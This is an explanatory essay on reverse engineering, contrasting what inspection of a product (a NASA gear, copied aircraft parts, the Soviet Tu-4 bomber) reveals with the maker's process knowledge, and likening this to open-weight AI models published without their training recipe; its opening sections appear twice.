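# What a copied product reveals and what it hides: product knowledge, process knowledge and AI model weights

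## What inspection of a product shows and what only its maker knows

Reverse engineering means working out a product's design, and if possible a way to make it, from finished examples. Engineers do it to replace spare parts that nobody sells any more, to see what a competitor has done, and sometimes to build a rival's machine themselves. Anyone with the right instruments can find out a product's shape and material, but much of what the maker knew about producing it leaves little or no trace on the product. This limit is familiar, but it has become interesting again because several companies now publish trained AI models as files that anyone can download, usually without the data and methods used to make them.

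### A steel gear and the file behind it

Townsend (1992), in *Improvement in Surface Fatigue Life of Hardened Gears by High-Intensity Shot Peening*, describes a gear that NASA ran in its test rigs. It has 28 teeth, measures 95 mm across, and is made of a nickel-chromium steel called AISI 9310. Someone who found one could learn a lot by inspecting it. They could count and measure the teeth, have a laboratory analyse a chip of the metal (0.10% carbon, 3.22% nickel, 1.21% chromium), and cut the gear open to learn that the outer millimetre is much harder than the core.

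A maker's records include information that the product doesn't reveal. In *Achievable Carburizing Specifications*, Kern (1990), a consulting metallurgist, lists at least fifteen items that a gear maker should record about carburizing, the operation that soaks carbon into the surface of hot steel. They range from the state of the steel before machining to the rules for rework and record-keeping. Some set temperatures, and others specify tests. In one test, a sample of the same steel goes into the furnace with each load, and the shop then shaves it down a few thousandths of an inch at a time and analyses the chips for carbon. Someone who has only the gear will never see that sample. The list also includes prohibitions and the reasons for them. For example, the shop may straighten a bent gear only while it is hot, because straightening can crack the hard skin and relieve stresses that help the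 gear resist fatigue.

A difference in process can greatly change how long a part lasts, even when the metal and dimensions are the same. Townsend made two groups of gears from one melt of steel, to one specification, and honed both to the same surface finish. Both were shot peened, a treatment in which a machine bombards the surface with small steel balls, but one group got larger shot at higher intensity. Those gears lasted 2.15 times as long before their surfaces pitted. Someone who examined the gears with calipers and chemical analysis would take the two kinds for the same gear. Someone who thought to measure the stress locked into the metal could tell them apart, because a twentieth of a millimetre below the surface it was 540% higher in the heavily peened gears.

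Product knowledge is what anyone can learn about a thing by examining and testing it. Process knowledge is what its maker knows about how to make it, including how to prepare the materials, what order to work in, which settings, limits and tests to use, and the reasons for these choices. American defence procurement draws a similar line. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a standard contract clause, separates "form, fit, and function data", which describe an item well enough to identify an interchangeable one, from "detailed manufacturing or process data", which cover the steps, sequences and conditions of production. Even where the contractor paid for the development, the government gets unlimited rights in the form, fit and function data, but the contractor can restrict the manufacturing data. A 1976 Pentagon report on export controls relied on much the same distinction. Form, fit and function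 data match product knowledge only loosely, because they give the dimensions a part is required to have, whereas inspection gives the actual dimensions of the part inspected.

Some process knowledge is tacit, meaning that people hold it as skill and have not written it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams", and argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb. Their definition, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, leaves open whether anyone could write such knowledge down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* argues that the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka misread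 him by claiming that tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge. This dispute matters more to someone who has stolen the file and still makes bad gears than to someone who has only a gear.

The maker's file on a gear can be incomplete, and inspecting the gear can turn up things the maker does not know. Kern reports on a large company that logged 1,048 major premature failures in 25 years and whose carburizing specification was three lines long. Handschuh, Krantz and colleagues (2007) cut up gears of the NASA design after testing them for *Investigation of Low-Cycle Bending Fatigue of AISI 9310 Steel Spur Gears*, and found more impurities than the specified vacuum-melted steel should have contained.

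### Three grades of disclosure

Someone who finds a sample of a product can directly observe some facts about how it came to be, such as the number of teeth on a gear. They can infer others with some error, but they can't recover the rest from the sample.

Most of the arguments are about what can be inferred from a product. Fromer (2014), in *A Legal Tangle of Secrets and Disclosures in Trade*, retells a lawsuit that shows why, *Tabor v. Hoffman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Tabor sold a pump on the open market. To cast its parts he had made 36 patterns, the models around which a foundry forms its moulds, and he kept them private. Because metal shrinks and expands, a pattern differs in size from the part it produces, so nobody could get the patterns' sizes directly by measuring the pump. Tabor said he had needed a series of experiments to get the patterns right. A pattern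 maker named Walz copied them for a competitor, Hoffman, and Tabor sued.

Hoffman's side answered that there was no secret to steal. Six pattern makers and a moulder testified that a competent man could easily estimate the shrinkage from known rules, and the trial court accepted that he could make a set of patterns from the pump alone. But a moulder also testified that different pattern makers used different rules and would get different patterns from the same piece. Tabor had used no rule. He said that he "used my judgment in the matter", which is a clear example of tacit knowledge. I think both sides had a point about the facts, since an estimate may be easy to make and still be inaccurate. Tabor won the case. Hoffman was free to copy the pump and work out patterns from it, but not to take Tabor's.

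## What inspection of a product shows and what only its maker knows

Reverse engineering means working out a product's design, and if possible a way to make it, from finished examples. Engineers do it to replace spare parts that are no longer sold, to see what a competitor has done, and sometimes to build a rival's machine themselves. Anyone with the right instruments can find out a product's shape and material, but much of what the maker knew about producing it leaves little or no trace on it. This limit now also applies to trained AI models, which several companies publish as files that anyone can download, usually without the data and methods used to make them.

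### A steel gear and the file behind it

*Improvement in Surface Fatigue Life of Hardened Gears by High-Intensity Shot Peening* (Townsend, 1992) describes a gear that NASA ran in its test rigs. It has 28 teeth, measures 95 mm across, and is made of AISI 9310, a nickel-chromium steel. Someone who found one could learn a lot by inspecting it. They could count and measure the teeth, have a laboratory analyse a chip of the metal (0.10% carbon, 3.22% nickel, 1.21% chromium), and cut the gear open to learn that the outer millimetre is much harder than the core.

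The maker's file holds information that the product does not show. *Achievable Carburizing Specifications*, by the consulting metallurgist Kern (1990), sets out what a gear maker should write down about carburizing, the operation that soaks carbon into the surface of hot steel. Kern's minimum is fifteen articles, running from the state of the steel before machining to the rules for rework and record-keeping. Some of them set temperatures, and others set tests. In one test, a sample of the same steel goes into the furnace with each load, and the shop afterwards shaves it down a few thousandths of an inch at a time and analyses the chips for carbon. Someone who has only the finished gear cannot examine that sample. The articles also include prohibitions and the reasons for them. For example, the shop may straighten a bent gear only while it is hot, because straightening can crack the hard skin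 and relieve stresses that help the gear resist fatigue.

Two parts with the same metal and dimensions can perform differently because of how they were made. Townsend made two groups of gears from one melt of steel, to one specification, and honed both to the same surface finish. Both were shot peened, a process in which a machine bombards the surface with small steel balls, but one group got larger shot at higher intensity. Those gears lasted 2.15 times as long before their surfaces pitted. Someone who checked only the dimensions and chemistry would take the two kinds for the same gear. To find the difference, they would have to think of measuring the stress locked into the metal, which was 540% higher in the heavily peened gears at a twentieth of a millimetre below the surface.

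Product knowledge is what anyone can learn about a thing by examining and testing it. Process knowledge is what its maker knows about how to make it, including how to prepare the materials, what order to work in, which settings, limits and tests to use, and the reasons for these choices. American defence procurement draws a similar line. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a standard contract clause, separates "form, fit, and function data", which describe an item well enough to identify an interchangeable one, from "detailed manufacturing or process data", which cover the steps, sequences and conditions of production. Even when the contractor paid for the development, the government gets unlimited rights in the form, fit and function data, but the contractor can restrict the manufacturing data. A 1976 Pentagon report on export controls relied on much the same distinction. Form, fit and function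 data match product knowledge only loosely, because they specify the dimensions a part must have, while inspection shows only the dimensions of the part inspected.

Some process knowledge is tacit, meaning that people hold it as skill and have not written it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams", and argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Their definition, as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes it, leaves open whether anyone could write such knowledge down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that "we can know more than we can tell". *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* objects that this idea was eclipsed by the management theorist Ikujiro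 Nonaka's claim that tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge. Whether tacit knowledge can be written down matters more to someone who has stolen the file for a gear and still makes bad gears than to someone who has only the gear.

The maker's file can be incomplete, and inspecting the gear can reveal things the maker does not know. Kern reports on a large company that logged 1,048 major premature failures in 25 years and whose carburizing specification was three lines long. Handschuh, Krantz and colleagues (2007), in *Investigation of Low-Cycle Bending Fatigue of AISI 9310 Steel Spur Gears*, inspected gears of nearly the same design after testing and found more impurities than the vacuum-melted steel in the specification should have contained.

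### Three grades of disclosure

Facts about a product and how it was made fall into three groups. Someone who examines a sample can observe some directly, such as the number of teeth on a gear, and infer others with some error. The rest cannot be recovered from the sample.

Most disputes are about what can be inferred from the product. *A Legal Tangle of Secrets and Disclosures in Trade* (Fromer, 2014) retells an old American example, *Tabor v. Hoffman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Tabor sold a pump on the open market. To cast its parts he had made 36 patterns, the models around which a foundry forms its moulds, and he kept them private. The patterns differed in size from the finished parts because metal shrinks and expands, so measuring the pump did not directly give their dimensions. Tabor said he had needed a series of experiments to get them right. A pattern maker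 named Walz copied the patterns for a competitor, Hoffman, and Tabor sued.

Hoffman answered that there was no secret to steal. Six pattern makers and a moulder testified that a man like Walz could easily estimate the shrinkage from known rules, and the trial court accepted that a competent pattern maker could work from the pump alone. But there was also testimony that different pattern makers used different rules and would get different patterns from the same piece. Tabor himself had used no rule but, in his words, "used my judgment in the matter", which is a clear example of tacit knowledge. Both men may have been right on the facts, since a pattern maker could easily estimate the shrinkage and still get it wrong. Tabor won, and Hoffman was free to copy the pump but not to take the patterns.

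In *The fundamentals of barriers to reverse engineering*, Curtis, Harston and Mattson (2011) ran into the same kind of error in their own workshop. They took a pair of non-circular brass gears out of a photocopier, measured them optically, checked the motion in software, and cut acrylic prototypes at five times the size. The brass copies they then cut ran worse than the originals.

The facts that no one can recover from a product are often about other objects, such as the furnace sample that the shop cut into chips, the gears that failed inspection, and the gears from an earlier trial with a different setting. A better microscope can't reveal these facts, but it can let someone measure what they would otherwise have to guess, as with the peened gears. How firmly a fact can be established therefore depends partly on who examines the product and what equipment they use.

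### Working backwards

The general difficulty fits in one line:

product = F(inputs, process, chance)

F stands for whatever happens in the factory. The inputs are the materials, the process is what the maker does to them, and chance covers what the maker does not control. In a 1974 trade-secrets judgment reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the US Supreme Court described reverse engineering as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process". In the equation, this means knowing the left side and solving for a term on the right. Several combinations of inputs and process may give the same product, in which case inspecting the product cannot show which one the maker used.

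Measuring a finished gear does not uniquely determine the design values its maker used. Two of these values are the module *m*, which measures tooth size, and the profile angle *α*, which measures how steeply the tooth flanks lean. The curve of the flank depends on a base circle, whose diameter for a gear with *z* teeth is *z* × *m* × cos *α*. With 18 teeth, a module of 5 mm and an angle of 20°, the diameter is 84.6 mm. A module of 5.1 mm and an angle of about 22.9° give the same diameter, and the designer can adjust a further parameter to make the tooth thickness match as well. Konecki, Wojtkowiak and Talaśka (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of the Reverse Engineering Process*, show that any such gear has infinitely many equivalent descriptions, within practical limits. When they measured one gear on a specialised machine, the results differed depending on which part of the tooth flank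 the probe had touched.

If all the descriptions yield the same gear, a copier can usually use any of them. But Konecki and colleagues point out that if the shop cuts the teeth with a hob (a rotating cutter), a different module slightly changes the curve at the root of the tooth, and therefore the tooth's bending strength. The two gears were identical only in the features that the equation covered.

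Random variation in manufacturing can also mislead the finder. Kern warns that when the quality of heat treatment slips, it slips erratically, so a single gear can have some excellent teeth and some very poor ones. Examining more gears helps the finder see which features vary and which stay constant. But when two processes lead to the same product, more samples can't show which one was used, and the finder needs outside evidence, such as a patent, the usual practice of the trade or a former employee.

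### What makes a product hard to read

Curtis and colleagues call anything that impedes the extraction of information from a product a barrier. Barriers come from the product's own complexity and from limits in the skill and resources (instruments, software, enough samples to break) of the people studying it. Some information is also "stickier", a term they take from Eric von Hippel, meaning that it costs more to move to where someone can use it. Makers can deliberately raise the barriers by hiding a critical part among trivial ones or removing the evidence of a manufacturing step.

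They quantified this using a tiny L-shaped copper beam, similar to one in the connectors of some mobile phones. They designed six variants that all bend by 0.15 mm under the same load, and estimated how long a competitor would need to extract each design. Their formula, adapted from the one for a capacitor's discharge, gives a time of about three times the number of facts divided by the rate at which a team can read them. Reading a dimension takes about 16 seconds, while reading the orientation of the metal's crystal grains takes ten hours.

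| Beam | Hardest thing to read | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copper | Dimensions, with calipers and radius gauges | 46 minutes |
| Curved edges | Curves, with an optical comparator | 70 minutes |
| One layer with oriented grain | Grain, with an electron microscope | 31 hours |
| Four bonded layers, each oriented differently | Grain of each layer | 121 hours |

The hours are rough because the rates come from the team's own experience and tests. They are probably too low for the layered beam, since the estimate assumes a competitor knows at once that the beam has four layers, and the bonding is barely visible to the naked eye. The hours also include only the time needed to get the information, not the time needed to learn to bond the layers afterward.

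### Copying, altering, improving

How much a missing fact matters depends on what the finder wants to do. The thesis *Foundations of a reverse engineering methodology* defines reverse engineering broadly as learning from existing products how to create better ones, but focuses on recreating parts to an acceptable accuracy. Creating a better product, recreating a part and altering an existing product are very different tasks.

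Making another copy takes the least knowledge. The copier needs the dimensions, the materials and a process that works, even if it differs from the maker's. Curtis and colleagues call the strict version the "as-built" approach, in which the copier reproduces everything, including what they don't understand.

Altering a product requires knowing its design intent, which is the nominal values the designer was aiming at and the relations between parts that have to hold. Someone who wants a gear to carry a heavier load has to know which features carry the load now and how much margin they have. A scan of the gear's shape does not settle this, as *Reverse engineering of geometric design parameters using shape information* showed in an attempt to work back from a gear's geometry to its strength requirements.

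Making a better successor takes even more knowledge, because the finder needs to know what happens at settings the maker did not use. NASA's researchers had this knowledge for peening because they had tested gears with none, a medium amount and a heavy amount. The gears with medium peening lasted 1.6 times as long as the unpeened ones, and those with heavy peening lasted longer still. Someone who found just one of these gears could copy its peening exactly and still not know whether more or less would make the gear last longer.

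### Trained models as products

A trained AI model is also a product whose maker keeps a file on it. A language model, the kind that runs a chatbot, consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic the calculation has and how each feeds the next. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the calculation uses. Together, the architecture and weights determine how the model turns input into output.

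Training sets these numbers automatically. It usually starts from random values, and a program adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. This first and largest stage produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions helpfully or decline some of them. The training recipe is everything used to produce the weights: the data and their proportions, the order of the stages, the settings, the code and the checks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the recipe.

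The equation carries over easily enough:

weights = F(data, rest of the recipe, chance)

Training an AI model involves chance, partly because the weights start at random values and the examples are shuffled. It is less clear whether someone who downloads a model is in the same position as someone who captures a machine, able to use it but unable to see how its maker arrived at it. Someone who captures a machine has to build any second one themselves, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly at almost no cost. Each weight can also be read exactly, unlike the dimensions of a gear, but a single weight means very little by itself.

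## Copying a metal part from a sample

After a weapon has been in service for some years, the US military can often buy a spare part for it from only one company, and at a higher price than before. To get competing bids, the military needs drawings that another workshop could follow. Sometimes it has none, or has no right to share the ones it has. The *Reverse Engineering Handbook* (MIL-HDBK-115; US Army, 2006) explains how to produce new drawings from the part itself. It is based on a trial that ran from July 1985 to April 1987.

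The Army allows this only after every other way of getting the data has failed. Nobody who recently worked for the original maker may take part, the engineers may not visit the maker's plant, and a government office screens every document they receive for proprietary information. These rules exist for legal reasons, but they also cut the engineers off from most process knowledge. The handbook therefore gives a good idea of how far a team can get with the part, some unrestricted documents and a laboratory.

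Companies also copy aircraft parts, and in the United States they need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell them. A company without a licence from the original maker can try to show that its design is identical to the approved one, or use tests and calculations to show that its part meets the safety requirements. The FAA's *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023) tells the agency's engineers to reject claims of identity based only on reverse engineering, because the applicant is unlikely to be able to show that the tolerances, processes and manufacturing specifications match. Most copiers therefore have to rely on tests and calculations, and the FAA has published a good deal of advice on what they are likely to miss.

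### Measuring the part

The Army's engineers start with new parts from stock if they can, because tolerances are hard to work out from worn ones. Before taking an assembly apart, they photograph it and record the clearances between moving pieces and the torque on the fasteners, because dismantling it would destroy this information. As they dismantle it, they sample any grease before cleaning the parts. They then measure every piece and cut open whatever they could not take apart.

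Engineers can simply measure most dimensions, but they have to interpret others. If a bearing seat departs from the bearing manufacturer's recommendations, the part's maker may have made a mistake or had a reason. A hole that does nothing in the finished part may have helped hold it during machining, so the Army would mark the hole as optional on the new drawing. A punch leaves a smooth, straight band at one end of a hole, and the band's length usually doesn't matter. But if the band takes up more than a quarter of the hole's length, the maker may have set the punch and die unusually close together to create a surface that could carry a load. An odd thread may also be deliberate, because some manufacturers cut unique threads to prevent copying.

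When the engineers can't explain a feature, the Army mostly advises copying it. They should keep a wire at its original length even if it looks too long, because shortening it could change the device's electrical behaviour. They should not round off a strange dimension where two parts meet unless they know the dimensions of the assembly the part fits into.

Someone copying a part doesn't know its tolerance, so they have to estimate it from similar parts, industry standards or the smoothness of the surface before choosing a measuring instrument. In *Guidance for Parts Manufacturer Approval of Turbine Engine and Auxiliary Power Unit Parts*, the FAA (2009) gives a rule of thumb that the measuring error should be at most a tenth of the expected tolerance. For the ball bearings in a jet engine, it suggests equipment accurate to a hundred-thousandth of an inch, or a quarter of a micrometre.

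A copier can measure a part accurately and still produce a bad drawing. Every drawing locates features from certain reference surfaces, which engineers call datums, and nothing on the part shows which surfaces the designer picked. *Geometry and Dimensional Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis* (FAA, 2025) shows how a copier who picks a different datum can end up with a part that jams against its neighbour. Measuring can also distort the part. Casting can lock stresses into a turbine blade, and when someone saws the blade open to measure its internal cooling passages, those stresses make the metal spring into a slightly different shape.

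### Working out the tolerances

A designer sets a tolerance by working out how much a dimension can vary before the part stops fitting or fails too early. Samples show only how much the maker's output varied, not how much variation the design allows. The Army asks for at least two samples and warns that parts from one production lot may be too alike to show the allowable range, and may all have the same defect. For civil aircraft parts, the FAA (2014) says a copier usually needs at least three samples, from separate lots where possible.

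Suppose a copier measures the diameter of a steel pin on several samples and finds a standard deviation *s* of 0.01 mm. If the diameters follow a normal distribution, the copier can estimate the range that contains most of the maker's pins with what statisticians call a tolerance interval:

mean ± *k* × *s*

The factor *k* depends on the number of samples and on how confident the copier wants to be. The table below gives *k* for 95% confidence that the interval contains at least 95% of the maker's output. The last two columns give the results of a simpler method, in which the copier takes the smallest and largest measured diameters as the limits. These results are averages and assume that the true standard deviation is also 0.01 mm.

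| Samples | *k* | Width of tolerance interval | Average width of measured range | Average share of output within measured range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.92 | 0.198 mm | 0.017 mm | 50% |
| 10 | 3.38 | 0.068 mm | 0.031 mm | 82% |
| 30 | 2.55 | 0.051 mm | 0.041 mm | 94% |

The middle 95% of the maker's pins would span about 0.039 mm. With three samples, the tolerance interval is five times that wide, because three readings are very poor evidence of how much the pins vary. The measured range is less than half as wide as the true span. The two methods give closer results with more samples, but the copier would need 93 pins to be 95% confident that the measured range contained 95% of the output.

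The FAA chose the measured range. According to *Comments on DRAFT Advisory Circular (AC) 33-13* (2025), by the Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), a trade group for companies that make such copies, a copier could typically use two standard deviations either side of the mean before 2005. Since then, the limits have had to stay within the smallest and largest values measured, unless the copier has further evidence that a wider band is safe. The FAA acknowledged in its 2009 guidance that the resulting bands tend to be tighter than the original maker's. A copier who can't meet them may measure more parts or switch to a more precise method, such as grinding instead of milling. A copier who doesn't know the original tolerance may therefore pay for more precision than the original maker needed.

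There is a good argument for this, although it seems wasteful. In a 2025 draft, *Sample Size Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis*, the FAA points out that a maker may have "inspected in" the tolerance, by making parts that vary too much and then scrapping or reworking the bad ones. Suppose the drawing for the pin allows 0.015 mm either side of the target, and the process has a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. About 13% of the pins then fail inspection, and those that pass have a standard deviation of only about 0.0074 mm. But a tolerance interval calculated from thirty of them would run to about 0.019 mm either side, and would include pins that the maker would have rejected. The measured range would stay within the drawing's limits, as long as every sample had properly passed inspection.

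The copier can also infer a tolerance that is tighter than necessary. If the drawing allows 0.05 mm either side and the maker's grinder is much more precise than that, the samples will not show the full allowed range, however many the copier measures. Companies that copy biological medicines have the same difficulty when they infer acceptable ranges from batches they have bought.

Tolerances can vary even across one surface. Some makers let workers blend the trailing edge of a turbine blade by hand, so it varies more than the rest. The FAA warns copiers in its 2025 guidance not to apply the largest variation they find to the whole surface. It also warns against adding tolerances when one is meant to fall within another. For example, a surface may have one tolerance for its position and a smaller one for its shape, and the designer may have meant the whole shape to stay within the position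 limits. A copier who added the two would then allow more variation than the original design did.

The most promising way to set the tolerances is to look at what the part does. The Army suggests measuring the assembly that the part fits into and calculating the widest tolerances that still let everything fit and work. For example, the largest acceptable pin must still fit into the smallest acceptable hole. This can give a good tolerance, possibly a better one than the original, but the copier has designed it rather than recovered it from the sample.

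### Composition, hardness and heat treatment

To identify the metal, the Army's engineers send a piece to a laboratory for spectrographic analysis, which determines which elements it contains and how much of each. The suggested size is a one-inch cube. For tests of the metal's structure, the laboratory should get the whole part where possible, because careless cutting can alter the hardness readings.

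Composition is one of the easier things to measure, but a few samples don't show how much it is allowed to vary. According to the FAA's 2014 guidance, a copier who analyses only a few samples of an alloy will have a very narrow range for each ingredient, and may have trouble buying metal that falls within all of them. In practice, the copier can often recognise a standard alloy and use its published ranges. A metallurgist who analysed the NASA gear, for example, would see that its composition fits the ranges for AISI 9310. This doesn't work for a maker's private alloy, which has no published ranges.

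The laboratory then measures hardness, usually by pressing a hard point or ball into the metal, and cuts, polishes and etches a section to look at the grains under a microscope. The section shows how deep any hardened surface layer goes. It also shows whether the part was forged or machined from a bar, because the grain in a forged part follows the part's shape. But the copier also needs a heat treatment that will reproduce the metal, and more than one treatment can give the same hardness.

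A shop typically hardens steel by heating it and cooling it quickly, which leaves it brittle, and then tempers it by reheating it to a lower temperature. Tempering gives up some of the hardness in return for toughness. A longer time in the furnace has much the same effect on hardness as a higher temperature, and in 1945 the metallurgists John Hollomon and Leonard Jaffe combined the two in one number:

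*P* = *T* × (*C* + log₁₀ *t*)

*T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), *t* is the time in hours, and *C* is a constant that depends on the steel and is often close to 20. Treatments with the same *P* should give about the same hardness if the steel and its starting condition are the same.

If a part spent one hour at 600 °C (873 K), the logarithm of the time is zero, so *P* is 873 × 20, or about 17,460. Over ten hours the logarithm is 1, so the same *P* requires a *T* of 17,460 divided by 21, which is about 831 K, or 558 °C. A hundred hours at 521 °C also gives the same *P*. A copier who has measured the hardness has one equation with two unknowns, time and temperature, and more hardness readings won't help. They may also have the wrong value for *C*. If it were 15 for this steel, the ten-hour treatment would need 545 °C.

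*P* predicts hardness, but two parts with equal hardness can differ in toughness, so the copier can't simply choose the cheapest of these treatments. Some alloy steels, including many with nickel and chromium, become brittle if they spend a long time between roughly 375 and 575 °C or cool slowly through that range. Metallurgists call this temper embrittlement, and it happens because impurities such as phosphorus and tin collect at the boundaries between the grains and weaken them. A part held at 558 °C for ten hours is inside the range, while a part held at 600 °C for one hour is above it. The formula doesn't include cooling rate, but if the shop cools the second part quickly, it may survive a blow that snaps the first, especially in cold weather.

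A laboratory can detect the embrittlement by breaking notched bars with a swinging hammer and checking whether the crack ran along the grain boundaries. But the standard bar is 55 mm long and 10 mm square, and many parts are too small to cut one from. The test also shows only whether the metal is brittle or tough, not what furnace schedule it went through. A copier with a good list of the properties that matter could do without the schedule by trying treatments until the metal passed every test. The risk is leaving a property off the list. For parts that run hot, the list has to include resistance to creep, which gave Soviet engineers trouble when they copied British jet engines.

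In other cases hardness reveals the process. Aircraft rivets of the aluminium alloy 2024 get their strength from heating to about 495 °C and quenching in water. The soft annealed alloy has a Brinell hardness of about 47, and the treated alloy reaches about 120 after a few days at room temperature, so a quick test would show if someone had skipped the treatment. A hardness test doesn't help with the tempered steel because the conditions the copier wants to distinguish all give the same hardness.

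### From drawing to working copy

The Army's engineers record their findings in Level 3 drawings, which must be complete enough for a competent manufacturer to make the part without doing more design work or consulting the original designer. Besides dimensions and materials, the drawings may need to cover unusual processes, the order of critical assembly steps, and the criteria for inspection and testing. Much of this is process knowledge, and the engineers have to write their own because the sample revealed little of it.

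The law on aircraft parts similarly requires a copier to submit the information on dimensions, materials and processes needed to define the part's structural strength (*Application*, Code of Federal Regulations). According to the FAA's 2009 guidance, physical observation cannot reveal some aspects of the original design. The guidance lists 42 manufacturing processes that may need control, including brazing, plating and the tools that hold the work, and recommends that copiers submit a plan for validating the ones they use. A copier can evaluate the results of heat treatment and shot peening only by cutting parts up. It can't do that to the parts it sells, so it has to keep the process steady and cut up a few others.

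To find out what the drawings leave out, the Army recommends that a subcontractor make all the prototypes, so that people who did not write the drawings have to work from them. The engineers record every request to depart from the drawings. If the subcontractor has to call to ask how to do something, the engineers have probably found knowledge that was never written down.

Engineers then have to test the prototypes, usually without the original test instructions. The Army tells its engineers to work out the worst conditions the part could face, ask experts where such parts commonly fail, and use the answers to write new tests. It regards testing to the point of failure, by overload, fatigue, vibration or temperature, as the most convincing evidence that a copy is equivalent to the original.

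How many parts to test is a matter of some dispute. In its 2025 draft, the FAA complains that some applicants compare a few copies with a few originals, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the two are equivalent. With so few parts, the comparison could miss a real difference. To show equivalence, the applicant should first decide how large a difference *d* would be acceptable, and then test enough parts to rule out anything larger. For a property with standard deviation *s*, the number needed of each kind is

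*N* = 2 × *s*² × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ reflect how much risk of error the applicant will accept. In the FAA's example *s* is 8, *d* is 5 and the *z* values are 1.28 and 1.64, which gives 44 copies and 44 originals. The draft also offers a less rigorous alternative, which is ten originals from each of at least three lots.

MARPA replied that the FAA should drop the idea. Companies often copy a part because it is hard to get, so they may not be able to buy 44, or even 30. Makers don't have to mark their parts with a lot number, so a buyer often can't tell whether the samples came from three lots or one. MARPA also says that in 2016 it applied an earlier version of the method to parts that had flown safely for 15 years, and the method would have rejected them. MARPA's members would have to pay for the extra testing, but its points about supply and lot numbers are hard to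 dismiss. Its claim that the method would reject copies for being more uniform than the originals is weaker, because the FAA's formula compares averages and the draft allows for changes when the two groups vary by different amounts.

MARPA knows of no safety problem that came from a copier's misuse of statistics. The FAA's 2025 guidance on geometry does report that some copies had unintended differences in their dimensions that affected other parts of the engine, and that nobody noticed until the copies were in service. A larger sample might not have caught these differences if the copiers were measuring from the wrong surface.

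### Scrap, failed tests and exceptions

The copier could answer some of these questions by examining pins from the maker's scrap bin. If the maker accepted a pin that was 0.014 mm too thick and rejected one that was 0.016 mm too thick, a copier who had both would know the limit almost exactly, which they could not learn from thirty good pins. But the maker inspects pins to keep the rejected ones from reaching customers.

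Some parts that fail inspection reach customers. According to the FAA's 2025 guidance, review boards at engine makers examine parts outside the drawing limits and accept some of them because something else compensates for the fault. The maker does not publish these decisions, so a copier may buy one of these parts and take it for a normal one. The FAA advises copiers with enough samples to look for outliers. But its draft on sample sizes forbids them to discard an extreme part without proof that it did not conform to the design intent, and that proof is likely to be in the maker's files.

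Makers also sort good parts. They may sell a piston and sleeve as a matched pair, or pick parts from one end of the range for a particular engine model. Someone who buys the pieces separately sees two ordinary ranges of sizes and can't tell that the maker would never have put the largest piston in the smallest sleeve. Maintenance manuals don't help much, because they normally tell mechanics to check only what may have changed since the part was new.

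Tests leave even less evidence in the product. A factory may check its spot welds by pulling some apart, and those welds don't go to the customer. A copier can buy a finished assembly and pull its welds apart to learn how strong they were, but can't learn from this the weakest weld the maker would have accepted, or what went wrong with the settings the maker tried and abandoned.

A maker may also have decided how a part should fail. The FAA's 2009 guidance gives the example of a copier who strengthens the root of a turbine blade, where it slots into the disk. The original designer meant the blade to break before the disk, so that the engine would lose only one blade. With the stronger root, the post between two slots, which is part of the disk, may break first and release at least two blades and the post. Nobody could tell by looking at an undamaged blade that its root was weak on purpose.

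The US Army does not expect drawings to be enough for some parts. Its purchasing code V is for high-reliability parts whose failure would put people or equipment at unacceptable risk. Engineers assign the code when they can neither get the data to define and control the limits of reliability nor write an adequate specification. The Army then keeps buying the part from its existing source.

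## Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and Rolls-Royce jet engines

In the second half of the 1940s the Soviet aircraft industry copied an American bomber and two British jet engines without licences. Both efforts are popular examples of how much a country can copy from a sample without the maker's help. The bomber flew within two years and weighed almost the same as the original. The first jet engine did well on the test stand, but its turbine blades stretched in service. The same industry carried out both projects at about the same time, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the products than with the people copying them.

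### Taking a B-29 apart

The Soviet Union asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American wartime supply programme, but never got any. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft, and then it kept them.

Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* draws largely on the writings of Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked for the designer Andrei Tupolev. By the summer of 1945 the three flyable bombers were in Moscow. Tupolev's bureau dismantled one, kept another on the ground as a reference, and left the third flying so test pilots could learn how it behaved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the bureau also took parts from the wreck of the fourth. The engineers also had manuals they had found on board.

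Tupolev wanted to build a bomber of his own design, but Stalin ordered an exact copy because one change would force others. Teams took the aircraft apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece and analysed its material. They recorded about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings, though some accounts instead give 105,000 as the number of drawings. More than 900 factories and institutes then had to make the parts. At Tupolev's request, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers appointed a senior official from each ministry involved. These officials would have to explain any delay to Lavrentiy Beria, the feared chief of Stalin's security apparatus.

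The factory at Kazan got its drawings in April 1946 and finished its first aircraft on 28 February 1947, according to the website Nuclear Companion. The copy, which the Soviet air force called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Soviet factories built 847 of them.

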